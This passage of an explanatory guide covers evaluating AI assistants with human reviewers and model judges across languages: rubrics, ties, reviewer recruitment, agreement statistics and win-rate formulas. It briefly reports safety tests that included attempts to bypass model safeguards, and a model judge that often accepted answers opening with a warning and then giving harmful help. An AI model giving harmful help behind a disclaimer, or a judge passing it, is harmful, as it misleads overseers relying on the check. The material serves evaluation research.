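Graders need a list of what counts as harmful, since their own standards vary. Apple's 2024 safety taxonomy had 12 main categories and 51 subcategories. Apple tested harmful content, sensitive topics and factual accuracy on a separate set of more than a thousand adversarial prompts. It removed prompts that different versions of the model had consistently answered safely. Graders found violations in 6.3% of the server model's answers.

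Harmlessness needs to be judged together with helpfulness, because a model that refuses every request will rarely lose on harmlessness alone. For its safety prompts, Apple reported which answers graders preferred as both safe and helpful. On ordinary prompts, such as a request for a birthday message, the harmlessness comparison will usually be a tie because neither answer is likely to contain anything dangerous.

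Apple defined image understanding in 2026 as a model's ability to identify, extract and reason about visual content. Its 2025 tests included infographics, where the model has to combine text and pictures, and flyers from which a phone creates a calendar event. In the flyer task, a wrong date is a major issue because the user will miss the event, while leaving out the support band's name is minor at most. A misread date is also a truthfulness error, so the rubric should specify whether the answer loses marks once or under both criteria. Reviewers need to see the image at full size and, in a locale test, be able to read the language on it.

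### How much better?

When reviewers rate how strong their preference is, the company has to decide how much each level counts. In 2024 Apple trained a model on preferences its annotators had rated at four levels. For each level, it set a target probability that the preferred answer would win: 65% for "negligibly better", 75% for "slightly better", 85% for "better" and 95% for "significantly better". Apple chose these figures rather than measuring them, but it clearly treated "negligibly better" as weak evidence.

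Before reviewers start, the company has to decide how to convert the rating levels into wins, ties and losses. Suppose that over 100 prompts, reviewers find the new model at least slightly better on 40, negligibly better on 12, equal on 15, negligibly worse on 13 and at least slightly worse on 20. If negligible differences count, the new model wins 52%, ties 15% and loses 33%. If they are treated as ties, it wins 40%, ties 40% and loses 20%. The net preference hardly changes, from 19 points to 20, but only under the first rule could the company truthfully say that people preferred the new model "on most prompts". Apple didn't say which rule, if any, it used to count the ties in its published charts.

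Reviewers may also need a way to say that both answers failed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators could choose "Neither response is valid", and the team removed any sample where at least one of them did. Removing these samples makes sense for training data, but in an evaluation it would hide the prompts on which both models do worst. The company should instead keep them in the total as ties and report how many there are.

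### How the ratings and the overall choice fit together

In a side-by-side test, single-sided ratings show why one model won and make reviewers look at each dimension before giving a verdict. Apple used its single-sided questions to guide annotators' comparisons, and later found that including the ratings made its preference-predicting model more accurate.

Written criteria seem to matter more when a judge sees only one answer. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested their eight model judges with the full rubrics and with only the names of the five levels. The full rubrics raised agreement with human preferences by an average of 2.5 percentage points when the judges scored one answer at a time, but by only about one point when they saw both answers. Human reviewers may respond differently, though they can also use the second answer as a reference point.

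The ratings can also reveal careless or confused verdicts. Apple found in 2025 that when graders disagreed about which answer was better, they also tended to have trouble rating how helpful each answer was. It then trained a model to find prompts where the ratings and preferences were consistent. Training on those prompts raised overall satisfaction in human tests by 1.3–2.0% across various locales. An evaluator can more simply send back any form where the reviewer preferred the answer they had rated worse on every dimension. The reviewer may have a good reason, so the evaluator should ask for it instead of changing the verdict.

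It helps to have annotators briefly explain each choice, as they did in one or two sentences for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a language model sorted similar explanations by the factors they mentioned: 90.1% cited factors close to helpfulness, and only 5.9% cited style. The researchers credited their guidelines, which told annotators to focus on substance. But people told to focus on substance will naturally give substantive reasons, even if polish influenced them without their noticing.

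### A free choice or a fixed rule

The simplest way to get an overall result is to let reviewers choose freely after they have rated the dimensions. They can then consider things the rubric left out, and give more weight to truth in a medical question than in a limerick. But nobody else can see the weights they use. If reviewers in one country care more about politeness than those in another, the same improvement in accuracy will produce different win rates. The company can't tell from the overall choices alone whether the model performs differently in the two countries or the reviewers weight the dimensions differently.

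The alternative is to calculate the result from the ratings, as Apple did in 2024 for its summaries. Graders rated each summary good, neutral or poor on composition, comprehensiveness, groundedness, following instructions and harmfulness. A summary was poor if any rating was poor, good if all five were good, and neutral otherwise. For notifications, 74.9% of the summaries from Apple's model were good and 10.0% were poor, so about 15% were neutral.

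This rule suits a feature where one bad mistake ruins the result. A well-written summary that puts a Thursday meeting on Tuesday is worse than no summary. The rule becomes harsher with every dimension the company adds. If an answer has a 90% chance of being good on each dimension, and the chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of being good on all five (0.9⁵) and would have a 35% chance with ten. In practice the ratings are related, so the drop would be smaller. In a side-by-side test the rule also produces many ties, because two poor answers get the same result even when one is far worse.

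For a general assistant, a free choice is probably the better headline result because it is closest to what users do. The company can add one fixed rule, that an answer with a major truthfulness or harmlessness issue can't beat an answer with neither. It should then publish how many verdicts the rule changed in each locale.

### Other ways to design the form

Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate each answer on its own instead of comparing answers, scoring it from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. They argued that a ranking can show that one model is stronger than another without showing whether the stronger model invents facts 1% or 50% of the time. This is a good argument for collecting single-sided ratings, although their five criteria don't include truthfulness.

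Their results also show how much the choice of criterion matters. Among four models, GPT-4 had the highest score in 10 of the 20 combinations of criterion and evaluator, but Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had the highest average scores for understandability and harmlessness. All the evaluators rated many models close to perfect on understandability, so this criterion barely distinguished them. A company comparing two strong models should expect the same and spend its reviewers' time on other criteria.

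Mikhailov and colleagues kept the comparison but applied it to each criterion. Their 15 annotators, all native English speakers, compared pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each judgement in writing. They had to judge each criterion independently, and could say that A was better, B was better, both were good or both were bad. Splitting ties into "both good" and "both bad" recovers some of the information that a comparison normally loses, and adds almost no work for the annotator.

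The dataset covers 1,242 comparisons and was the test set for a competition to predict the annotators' choices. The winning system was right 94% of the time on safety and 75% on truthfulness, but only 39% on overall quality and 30% on naturalness, where guessing would give 25%. Safety was probably easier to predict because the two responses in most pairs were equally safe, so "both are good" was nearly always correct. Naturalness and overall quality depend more on taste. Asking about overall quality separately, as Mikhailov and colleagues did, avoids assuming that it is the sum of the other criteria.

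In all these designs, experts wrote the criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which members of the public helped write them. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. They then rated six suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each.

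The criteria often conflict. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants favoured stating "a clear moral objection" to discrimination, and also favoured a neutral tone that didn't scold the user. No answer can fully do both. The full list keeps such conflicts, and its scoring formula adds up the criteria that an answer meets:

contribution of one criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

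A criterion that 16 people rated +8 on average adds 16 points, while one that a single person rated +8 adds 8. OpenAI then divides the total by the highest possible score. A second version keeps up to four highly rated criteria compatible with each other and scores an answer by the share of them it meets.

The full and short lists predicted preferences about equally well. In a test with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, participants chose the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the full list matched the order of 75% of pairs and the short one 76%. This suggests that a few well-chosen criteria can predict preferences about as well as fifteen, which is useful for anyone paying reviewers by the hour. But Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views among their participants. A company that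 wrote one short list for 20 locales could easily apply the majority's taste to everyone else.

### A worked example

Suppose a user in Leeds says that a coat they bought online arrived yesterday. Nothing is wrong with it, but they have changed their mind and want to know how long they have to return it. They ask for fewer than 60 words. Two invented answers follow.

| Plain answer | Polished answer |
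|---|---|
| You have 14 days after it arrives to tell the shop you are cancelling. After you tell the shop you have 14 more days to send it back. You may have to pay for postage. Some shops allow longer. | Changed your mind? No problem! **Deadline:** 30 days from delivery. **Next step:** email the shop, then post the coat back. **Refund:** the shop must pay you within 14 days of getting it back. Hope you find one you love! |

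The plain answer is right. In Britain, 30 days is the usual limit for rejecting faulty goods, so the polished answer gives a real rule that doesn't apply here. A user who relied on it and waited three weeks could lose the right to a refund. A careful reviewer might fill in the form like this, with presentation split into layout and tone:

| Rating | Plain answer | Polished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | No issue | No issue |
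| Truthfulness | No issue | Major issue: wrong deadline |
| Harmlessness | No issue | No issue |
| Layout | Minor issue: the deadline is hard to spot | No issue |
| Tone | Minor issue: abrupt | No issue |
| Length | Just right | Just right |

For the overall preference, the reviewer rates the plain answer "significantly better" and explains that the other one could make the user lose their refund.

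Suppose the company calculates the winner instead. It gives two points for no issue, one for a minor issue and none for a major issue, and leaves out length because both answers are the right length. With equal weights, the answers tie at eight points each. The polished answer loses two points for its error, and the plain one loses a point for layout and another for tone. If the company had used a single presentation rating, the plain answer would have won by seven points to six. Splitting a dimension in two doubles its weight unless the company adjusts the weights.

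The table below shows the scores as the weight on truthfulness rises, and when the reviewer thinks the error is minor or doesn't notice it. The plain answer's score comes first.

| How the reviewer rates the wrong deadline | Truthfulness counts once | Counts twice | Counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major issue | 8–8, tie | 10–8, plain wins | 12–8, plain wins |
| Minor issue | 8–9, polished wins | 10–10, tie | 12–11, plain wins |
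| No issue (error missed) | 8–10, polished wins | 10–12, polished wins | 12–14, polished wins |

Apple's summary rule can be applied here if a major issue counts as poor, a minor issue as neutral and no issue as good. The plain answer then wins if the error is major, ties if it is minor, and loses to the polished answer if the reviewer misses it.

Giving truthfulness more weight therefore helps only if the reviewer finds the error. In this case the reviewer would need to check one number, which takes about a minute with a consumer advice site. The rubric should tell reviewers to check the claim the user is most likely to act on before they rate anything else.

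## Choosing and checking the reviewers

Whether a reviewer notices a wrong deadline depends on what they know and how long they spend checking. The people best at finding such errors may want different things from an assistant than its users do, so for each part of the test a company has to decide whether it matters more that reviewers find errors or that they share users' preferences.

### Staff, contractors, crowd workers and users

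| Reviewers | What they know | What they cost | Whom they represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | The product and the rubric in detail | Salaries and training, even between tests | Few ordinary users |
| Contractors hired through a vendor | A subject or language that the company's staff lack | Pay by the hour or task, plus the vendor's fee | Skilled freelancers |
| Crowd workers | Everyday life, but little about the rubric | Low pay per comparison, but more checking | A broad public, if the company sets quotas |
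| Users who vote | What they wanted from the answer | No wages, but the company needs a live service | People who already use the service and choose to vote |

In 2024, Apple had full-time employees with strong writing and comprehension skills grade summaries of emails, messages and notifications. Each grader needed a bachelor's degree in a writing-related subject, had to complete training designed for the task, and had to keep scoring well against Apple's internal standards for grading quality. The continuing check is worth copying because a reviewer who passes an entry test can still become careless months later. The degree requirement makes sense for applying a detailed specification, but writing graduates may care more about punctuation than most people who glance at a notification.

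Crowd work is quicker to arrange. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid participants £9 an hour to talk to two models and compare them. The task took a median of 15 minutes, so each comparison cost about £2.25. At that rate, three judgments on each of 1,000 prompts would cost £6,750 before the platform's fee, though judging two finished answers should take less time than holding a conversation.

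Public sites such as Arena don't have to pay the users who vote. Petrova and colleagues criticise this approach because the voters are anonymous and select themselves, so nobody can say which population they represent. The three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to paid participants, so they have an interest in the argument. Their criticism is still fair for a company that wants the views of people in Denmark generally, not just those who enjoy testing chatbots.

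A company can also have a specialist check the facts in both answers and show the specialist's notes to ordinary reviewers before they choose. In the example of the returned coat, every reviewer would then know that the 30-day deadline was wrong. Because reviewers know about the errors, their preferences are a better guide to quality but a worse guide to what users will notice for themselves.

### Recruiting for several languages

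For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA collected 40,476 rated comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. One vendor, Scale AI, supplied annotators for general questions, science and coding, and another, Translated, supplied them for 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language they judged. Three to five people judged each sample independently. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

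The company Translated paid at least the local minimum wage. Scale AI set pay partly by the skills required and the regional cost of living. The same test can therefore cost several times as much in one locale as in another, which tempts companies to use fewer reviewers where wages are high.

The instructions required annotators to explain their choices in English, which ruled out people who spoke only the language under test. The guidelines also told annotators to assume that users were fluent in English, and to take two points off the clarity rating if a model answered a Chinese prompt in English but four if it answered in Japanese. That assumption may suit the people who wrote the original prompts, but a company launching an assistant in China would probably want to treat an English answer as a complete failure. Reviewers for a locale test should be able to comment in their own language,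 and the company can translate the comments.

Using different vendors can also make ratings differ between languages. On a scale from −3 to +3, Scale AI's annotators most often gave ratings near −2 or +2, while the ratings from Translated's annotators clustered around zero. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the models. The data can't separate the two explanations.

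A company that uses one vendor for English and another for German would face the same problem if it found more ties in German. It can check by having bilingual reviewers from both vendors judge the same 100 English pairs. If one group calls many more ties, the company should retrain the reviewers before it compares the locales.

### What "native speaker" leaves open

Reviewers for a locale test must at least be fluent in the language, but fluency doesn't show that they know the place. Among the annotators for the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 12.9% were in mainland China, 6.0% in Taiwan and 2.5% in Hong Kong. The researchers didn't distinguish Simplified from Traditional Chinese when selecting prompts, so someone in Taipei could have judged an answer written for a reader in Shanghai. For Portuguese, the pool had more than twice as many people in Brazil as in Portugal. These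 mixtures matter less for training data, but a company could not use such a pool to find out whether its assistant suits users in Lisbon.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint test by government AI safety bodies, gives a clearer example. The Canadian team adapted safety prompts into Cantonese, using the Hong Kong dialect, traditional characters and references familiar in Hong Kong. Its reviewers were native speakers, but they judged the models' answers in the legal and cultural setting of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test illegal requests no longer did so, because the requests were legal in Canada.

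Where reviewers live also affects their everyday knowledge. A Dane who left Copenhagen in 2010 may write perfect Danish but never have used Aula, the school platform in the earlier example prompt. Someone who grew up in Aarhus with Turkish as a first language may know Danish schools, shops and slang far better than a native speaker abroad, so a strict mother-tongue rule can exclude good reviewers. Age matters too, because a greeting that sounds friendly to a student may sound careless to a pensioner.

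For the Danish test, it is better to ask applicants separately where they went to school, where they have lived for the past five years, and which languages they use at home and at work. The company could then recruit 30 people who have lived in Denmark for at least five years, with ten in each of three age groups and no more than ten from Copenhagen. These numbers are invented, and 30 people can't represent a country in detail, but they would look less like a group of students than the 17 reviewers Wiyono and colleagues had for Indonesian.

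### Measuring agreement

The company needs to know how consistent the reviewers are before it trusts their verdicts. Suppose two Danish reviewers, Freja and Mikkel, judge the same 100 pairs of answers. In the table, the rows show Freja's choices and the columns show Mikkel's.

| | Mikkel: new model | Mikkel: tie | Mikkel: old model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Freja: new model** | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
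| **Freja: tie** | 5 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| **Freja: old model** | 5 | 7 | 18 | 30 |
| **Total** | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

Freja and Mikkel gave the same verdict on 40 + 12 + 18 = 70 pairs, so their raw agreement is 70%. They would agree on some pairs even if both ignored the answers. Each chose the new model half the time, so by chance they would both choose it on 25% of pairs (0.50 × 0.50). They would both call a tie on 5% (0.20 × 0.25) and both choose the old model on 7.5% (0.30 × 0.25), for a total chance agreement of 37.5%.

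Cohen's kappa, a widely used coefficient for two reviewers, measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which Whitehouse and colleagues used for MENLO, has the same reference points. It can also handle more than two reviewers and missing ratings, so it is more practical when 30 people each judge a different part of the prompt set.

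Kappa depends on how often reviewers use each verdict. If Freja and Mikkel had each chosen the new model on 80% of pairs, called a tie on 10% and chosen the old model on 10%, chance agreement would be 66%. The same raw agreement of 70% would then give a kappa of only 0.12. A low kappa can therefore mean that one model won most pairs rather than that the reviewers were careless. Publishing the whole table, or at least the raw agreement alongside kappa, lets readers tell the difference.

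The table also shows that the two people chose opposite models in only nine of the 30 disagreements. In the other 21, one person saw a difference and the other called a tie. A weighted kappa counts these smaller disagreements less. If choosing opposite models counts four times as much as disagreeing over a tie, the coefficient for the same 100 pairs rises from 0.52 to 0.61. Two published coefficients are comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

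Agreement scores are also comparable only if they were calculated at the same stage of data filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 overall and 0.857 for the multilingual part. But the researchers calculated these after keeping only the three ratings of each sample that agreed most closely and removing any sample where even those differed by more than two points. If five people gave ratings of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last two would be dropped and the remaining three would look almost unanimous. This is a reasonable way to clean training data, and the paper lists it among the reasons for its high agreement. In an evaluation, the company should measure agreement before it removes any ratings or samples.

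### Separating error from taste

Apple's graders disagreed on 20–30% of preference data in 2025, probably because of both errors and differences of taste. Graders' tastes differ on subjective prompts, such as a request for a birthday message. Graders are more likely to make errors on difficult or obscure prompts, because some of them don't know which answer is right.

Apple didn't say how it counted a difference, which affects what the figure means. Suppose three reviewers judge each pair of responses, with no ties allowed, and split two to one on 25% of the pairs. Two of the three possible pairings of reviewers disagree on each of those pairs, so two reviewers picked at random would disagree on only about 17% of all pairs. Either way, a company should expect even well-trained reviewers to disagree fairly often, and shouldn't treat every disagreement as a mistake.

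The usual remedy is a majority vote, but it affects error and taste differently. The table shows the chance that answer A wins the vote if each reviewer decides independently and there are no ties.

| Situation | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is correct, and 80% of reviewers can tell | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| A is correct, but only 30% of reviewers can tell | 30% | 22% | 16% |
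| Neither is wrong, and 60% of people prefer A's style | 60% | 65% | 68% |

Taking a majority vote among reviewers removes many of their mistakes if most of them can find the error in a response, but it makes the result worse if most of them miss it, as they might with a wrong tax deadline. Adding reviewers won't help in that case. The company needs better-informed reviewers or more time per prompt.

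When reviewers differ in taste, a majority vote exaggerates the larger group's lead. If 60% of Danes prefer short answers and the new model always gives short answers, it would win about 60% of individual choices but 68% of majority votes by five-person panels, and nearly all votes by large panels. The large-panel result would barely reflect the 40% who prefer more detail. For subjective prompts, the company should therefore publish the split of individual choices as well as the majority result.

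A company can find out why its reviewers disagree by showing them evidence. If they agree after seeing a link to the official rule, the disagreement was an error. The company can also give reviewers some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. A person with a stable preference will usually make the same choice, while someone who was guessing often won't. Vij and colleagues noticed that annotators in their safety tests sometimes changed their judgement when they saw the same prompt again.

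Training and quality checks should also separate errors from matters of taste. Many companies mix in test pairs with a known result and remove reviewers who get too many wrong. Those pairs should contain a clear error, such as a summary with the wrong date. If they test taste instead, the company will gradually remove reviewers who disagree with its preferences, and agreement will rise because the remaining reviewers share them.

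### HUMAINE: how preferences differ within two countries

Petrova and colleagues designed their HUMAINE evaluation to measure how tastes differ between groups. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and Britain and compared 28 language models. Their sample covered 22 demographic groups: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in Britain. One person could belong to several groups, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics. They then weighted the results to match census figures.

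Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, side by side, for at least three turns (the median was six). A small AI model checked for one-word messages and other signs of low effort, and participants who received three warnings had to leave. Fewer than 1.6% of participants left for this reason. The others chose a winner or a tie on four dimensions and then overall, giving 119,890 judgements in total.

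The share of ties varied greatly:

| Dimension | Ties |
|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| Task performance and reasoning | 32% among ages 18–34, rising to 39% among those 55 and over |
| Communication style | 17–20% in every age group |
| Overall winner | 10% |

The fifth dimension, not shown here, was how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation. People may have rated the models as tied on trust so often because the models were equally safe, or because the conversations gave little basis for judging it. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and a question about football, for example, reveals little about a model's ethics. A company that wants to compare models on safety needs prompts written to test it. The low share of overall ties shows that people will name a winner even when they see no difference on several of the criteria.

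Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Newer models have since replaced it, but the differences between groups are still informative. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in Britain, while Gemini came first in both countries.

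Some of this movement is probably noise. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared only about 130–190 times per group, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise should affect age, ethnicity and politics about equally, so it doesn't explain why age had nearly twice the effect of the other two.

If a company's British reviewers are mostly retired and its American ones are mostly students, it could easily mistake an age difference for a difference between countries. Using the same age quotas in every locale would avoid that. HUMAINE covered only two English-speaking countries, so it can't show how large the effect of age is in others, and it didn't analyse education or gender.

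### Where a model judge can stand in

Recruiting 30 people in every locale is expensive, so companies often ask whether a model judge could do some of the work. That depends on the language and the kind of judgment needed.

Vij and colleagues published the broadest official test in January 2026. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Britain and elsewhere tested two open models in ten languages, with prompts covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people then checked its labels. The judging model and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin Chinese (about 11%) and Korean, French and Farsi (between 6% and 9%).

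English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili were all at or below 5%. A company can't assume that a judge will work well in a language just because it is widely used online.

Agreement can be weak even when the discrepancy is fairly small, because people in this test rated most answers acceptable. If the judge and the reviewers had each accepted 80% of the Japanese answers, for example, they would have agreed on 68% by chance, and their actual agreement of 81.1% would give a kappa of about 0.41. The most common cause of disagreement was the judge accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. The test had few human reviewers in most languages, and it used safety labels for single answers, so it doesn't directly show how well a judge predicts preferences.

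When model judges score answers one at a time, their scores also depend on the language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave model judges professionally translated versions of the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. On a five-point scale, average scores differed by about half a point between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. In general, the less text a language had online, the higher its scores. With a second type of judge, trained to score answers, the share of answers above a single pass mark would have differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

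In many cases, these judges could still identify the better of two answers in the same language more than 90% of the time. Their generosity applies to both answers, so most of it cancels out in a side-by-side test, but not when a company compares single-sided ratings between locales. The difference between an average of 4.2 in Hindi and 3.8 in French might come entirely from the judge.

Model judges also show language bias in direct comparisons. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to pick the correct one of two answers to exam questions in 15 languages, showing each pair in both orders. The judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two judges were close to chance. The gaps between languages were smallest in mathematics and engineering and larger in subjects such as psychology and business, which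 depend more on culture. When only one of the answers was in English, most judges favoured it. That is a serious flaw in a locale test, where an English answer to a Danish prompt is normally a mistake. Each question had one correct answer, so the results probably apply more to judging facts than to judging tone.

Model judges may struggle to identify good writing in smaller languages. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) tested six models on Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. When three model judges compared texts in pairs, Mistral-7B had the highest win rate, at 53%, and YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B was second at 44%. Three native speakers then scored 100 of the texts one at a time and gave YandexGPT a clearly higher average than Mistral, 3.28 out of 5 against 2.52.

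The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither model lost any of its 34–36 comparisons, so the judges can't have preferred Mistral in a direct contest between the two. Mistral came first only because it beat the other models slightly more often. The native speakers also saw just 11 texts from each of the two. The judges' scores for individual texts are more worrying. For correct use of Bashkir, the judges gave the much older GPT-2 an average of 2.66 and YandexGPT 2.56, while the native speakers gave them 2.33 and 3.82. Across all the texts, the two sets of scores for this criterion had a correlation of only 0.16, which was not statistically significant.

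Agreement between a model judge and native speakers can be much higher in widely used languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare the helpfulness of answers to harmless prompts that look sensitive. The model's kappa with native speakers was 0.657 in English, 0.646 in Chinese and 0.627 in Korean, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. When neither the model nor the reviewer called a tie, they chose the same answer 88–93% of the time. But each language had only one reviewer, who judged about 100 pairs, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between languages.

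With only one reviewer, the company also can't compare the judge with another person. Freja and Mikkel had a kappa of 0.52. A judge whose kappa with each of them is about 0.50 agrees with them nearly as well as they agree with each other, but one with a kappa of 0.25 isn't ready to replace either of them. The company should make this comparison separately for each language and type of prompt.

Validating an automated judge also means checking the direction of its mistakes. Errors in both directions largely cancel out, but if a judge wrongly turns losses into wins on 10% of prompts, the new model's net preference rises by 20 percentage points, even though the judge agrees with people on the other 90%. Meta's judges for MENLO overestimated how much people preferred a newly trained model.

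### Combining a human sample with model ratings

Companies often use people to test a model judge and then discard the human ratings and rely on the judge alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends keeping both. The judge rates every prompt, people rate a random sample, and the company uses the sample to correct the judge's average:

corrected result = judge's average on all prompts + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the human sample

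Suppose a company has 2,000 prompts and scores each win as 1, tie as 0 and loss as −1. An automated judge gives the new model a net preference of 30 percentage points across all the prompts. On a random sample of 200, the automated judge gives it 28 points and people give it 14. The automated judge overstates the new model's lead by 28 − 14 = 14 points on the sample, so the corrected result for the full set is 30 − 14 = 16 points.

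The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the company picks the human sample at random. If it sends people only the prompts that look difficult, it will measure the judge's bias on difficult prompts and wrongly apply it to the rest. The method also treats human ratings as the truth, so it can't correct errors that the reviewers miss.

A good judge makes the human sample go further. Kim's formula for the number of human ratings, n, can be rearranged as:

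n = n* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N)

Here n* is the number of human ratings the company would need without a judge, and N is the number of prompts the judge rates. R² measures how well the judge's ratings predict the human ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a company would normally need 200 human ratings and R² is 0.7, then 2,000 judge ratings reduce the number of human ratings needed to 65. Further judge ratings help less and less, and the number of human ratings needed never falls below 60.

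A weak model judge only slightly reduces the number of human ratings needed. In the Bashkir study, the correlations between model and human scores were 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correct use of the language. Squaring these gives a rough R² for each, and at those values, with the same 2,000 model ratings, the company would still need about 161 human ratings for grammar, 180 for coherence and 196 for correct language. The real reduction might be smaller, because the Bashkir texts came from models of very different quality, which are easier to tell apart than a model and its predecessor.

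The company should therefore spend more of its budget for human ratings where the judge is weakest. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best split matches the precision of 200 human ratings with only 94, using 33 in the first half and 61 in the second. A poor split can need 195. These savings apply only to a single combined result. To publish a separate figure for Danish, the company needs enough Danish ratings to support it and a Danish pilot to find out how far the judge can be trusted there.

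## Calculating the win rate and its margin of error

When the reviewers finish, the company has three numbers for each locale: the win share (w), the tie share (t) and the loss share (l), which add up to 1. To combine them into a single win rate, the company has to decide how to treat ties, and that decision can change which model looks better.

### Four ways to count the same result

Suppose a company has two candidates to replace its current assistant, and reviewers compare each with it. Candidate A wins 48% of prompts, ties 12% and loses 40%. Candidate B wins 30%, ties 55% and loses 15%.

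| Measure | Formula | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate with ties kept in the total | w | 48% | 30% |
| Win rate with ties dropped | w / (w + l) | 55% | 67% |
| Win rate with ties counted as half | w + t/2 | 54% | 57.5% |
| Net preference | w − l | 8 points | 15 points |

Candidate B's headline figure ranges from 30% to 67%, depending on the formula. B looks better than A on three of the four measures, but A looks better if the company keeps ties in the total.

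If ties stay in the total but don't count as wins, they lower B's win rate as much as losses do. Dropping ties shows which model wins when reviewers see a difference, but not how often they see one. A model that won 2% of prompts and tied the rest would score 100%. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same information as the net preference, because w + t/2 = ½ + (w − l)/2, where w, t and l are the shares of wins, ties and losses. For example, a net preference of 15 points equals a win rate of 57.5% with ties counted as half.

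Net preference is probably the best headline figure, as long as the company publishes all three shares beside it. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) calls it "win difference" and lists "net benefit" and "favorability score" as alternative names.

How ties are counted matters less when every model has a similar share of them. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which compares models playing judges who question lawyers, gives win rates both with ties included in the total but not counted as wins and with each tie counted as half a win. The order of the models was nearly the same either way.

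A ratio of wins to losses leaves out ties. In 2025 Apple compared a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, with a version trained only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). It reported a win/loss ratio of 16:9 in human evaluations, or a win rate of 64% (16/25) without ties. The net preference, which is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, would be about 22 points if 20% of the comparisons were ties and about 11 points if 60% were. Apple didn't publish the tie share, so readers can't calculate the actual figure.

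In its 2026 announcement, Apple included ties in the total for text but excluded them from one image result. Readers can't compare the two percentages until they convert them to the same measure.

### What a tie means

Reviewers might call a tie because the two answers are equally good, because the prompt is so easy that any model would get it right, or because they can't tell which answer is better. The rule for combining their verdicts creates more ties. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* counted a comparison as a tie whenever the annotators disagreed, even if none of them had called it a tie.

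In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether ties show that two models are equally strong. They used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, covering text chat (106,000 votes), search (24,000) and images (30,000). Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each set were ties. Rating systems normally move two models' ratings closer together after a tie. Tang and colleagues switched this off in four rating systems and used the ratings to predict each new vote, including the ties.

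Ignoring ties improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, by about 1–3% in relative terms. With Bradley–Terry ratings on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Ignoring the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from ignoring ties specifically. This suggests that ties are not good evidence of equal strength.

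The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of other prompts ended in ties, about 48% of the easiest ones would. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Ties became less common only when the gap was in the widest tenth, by 4–11%.

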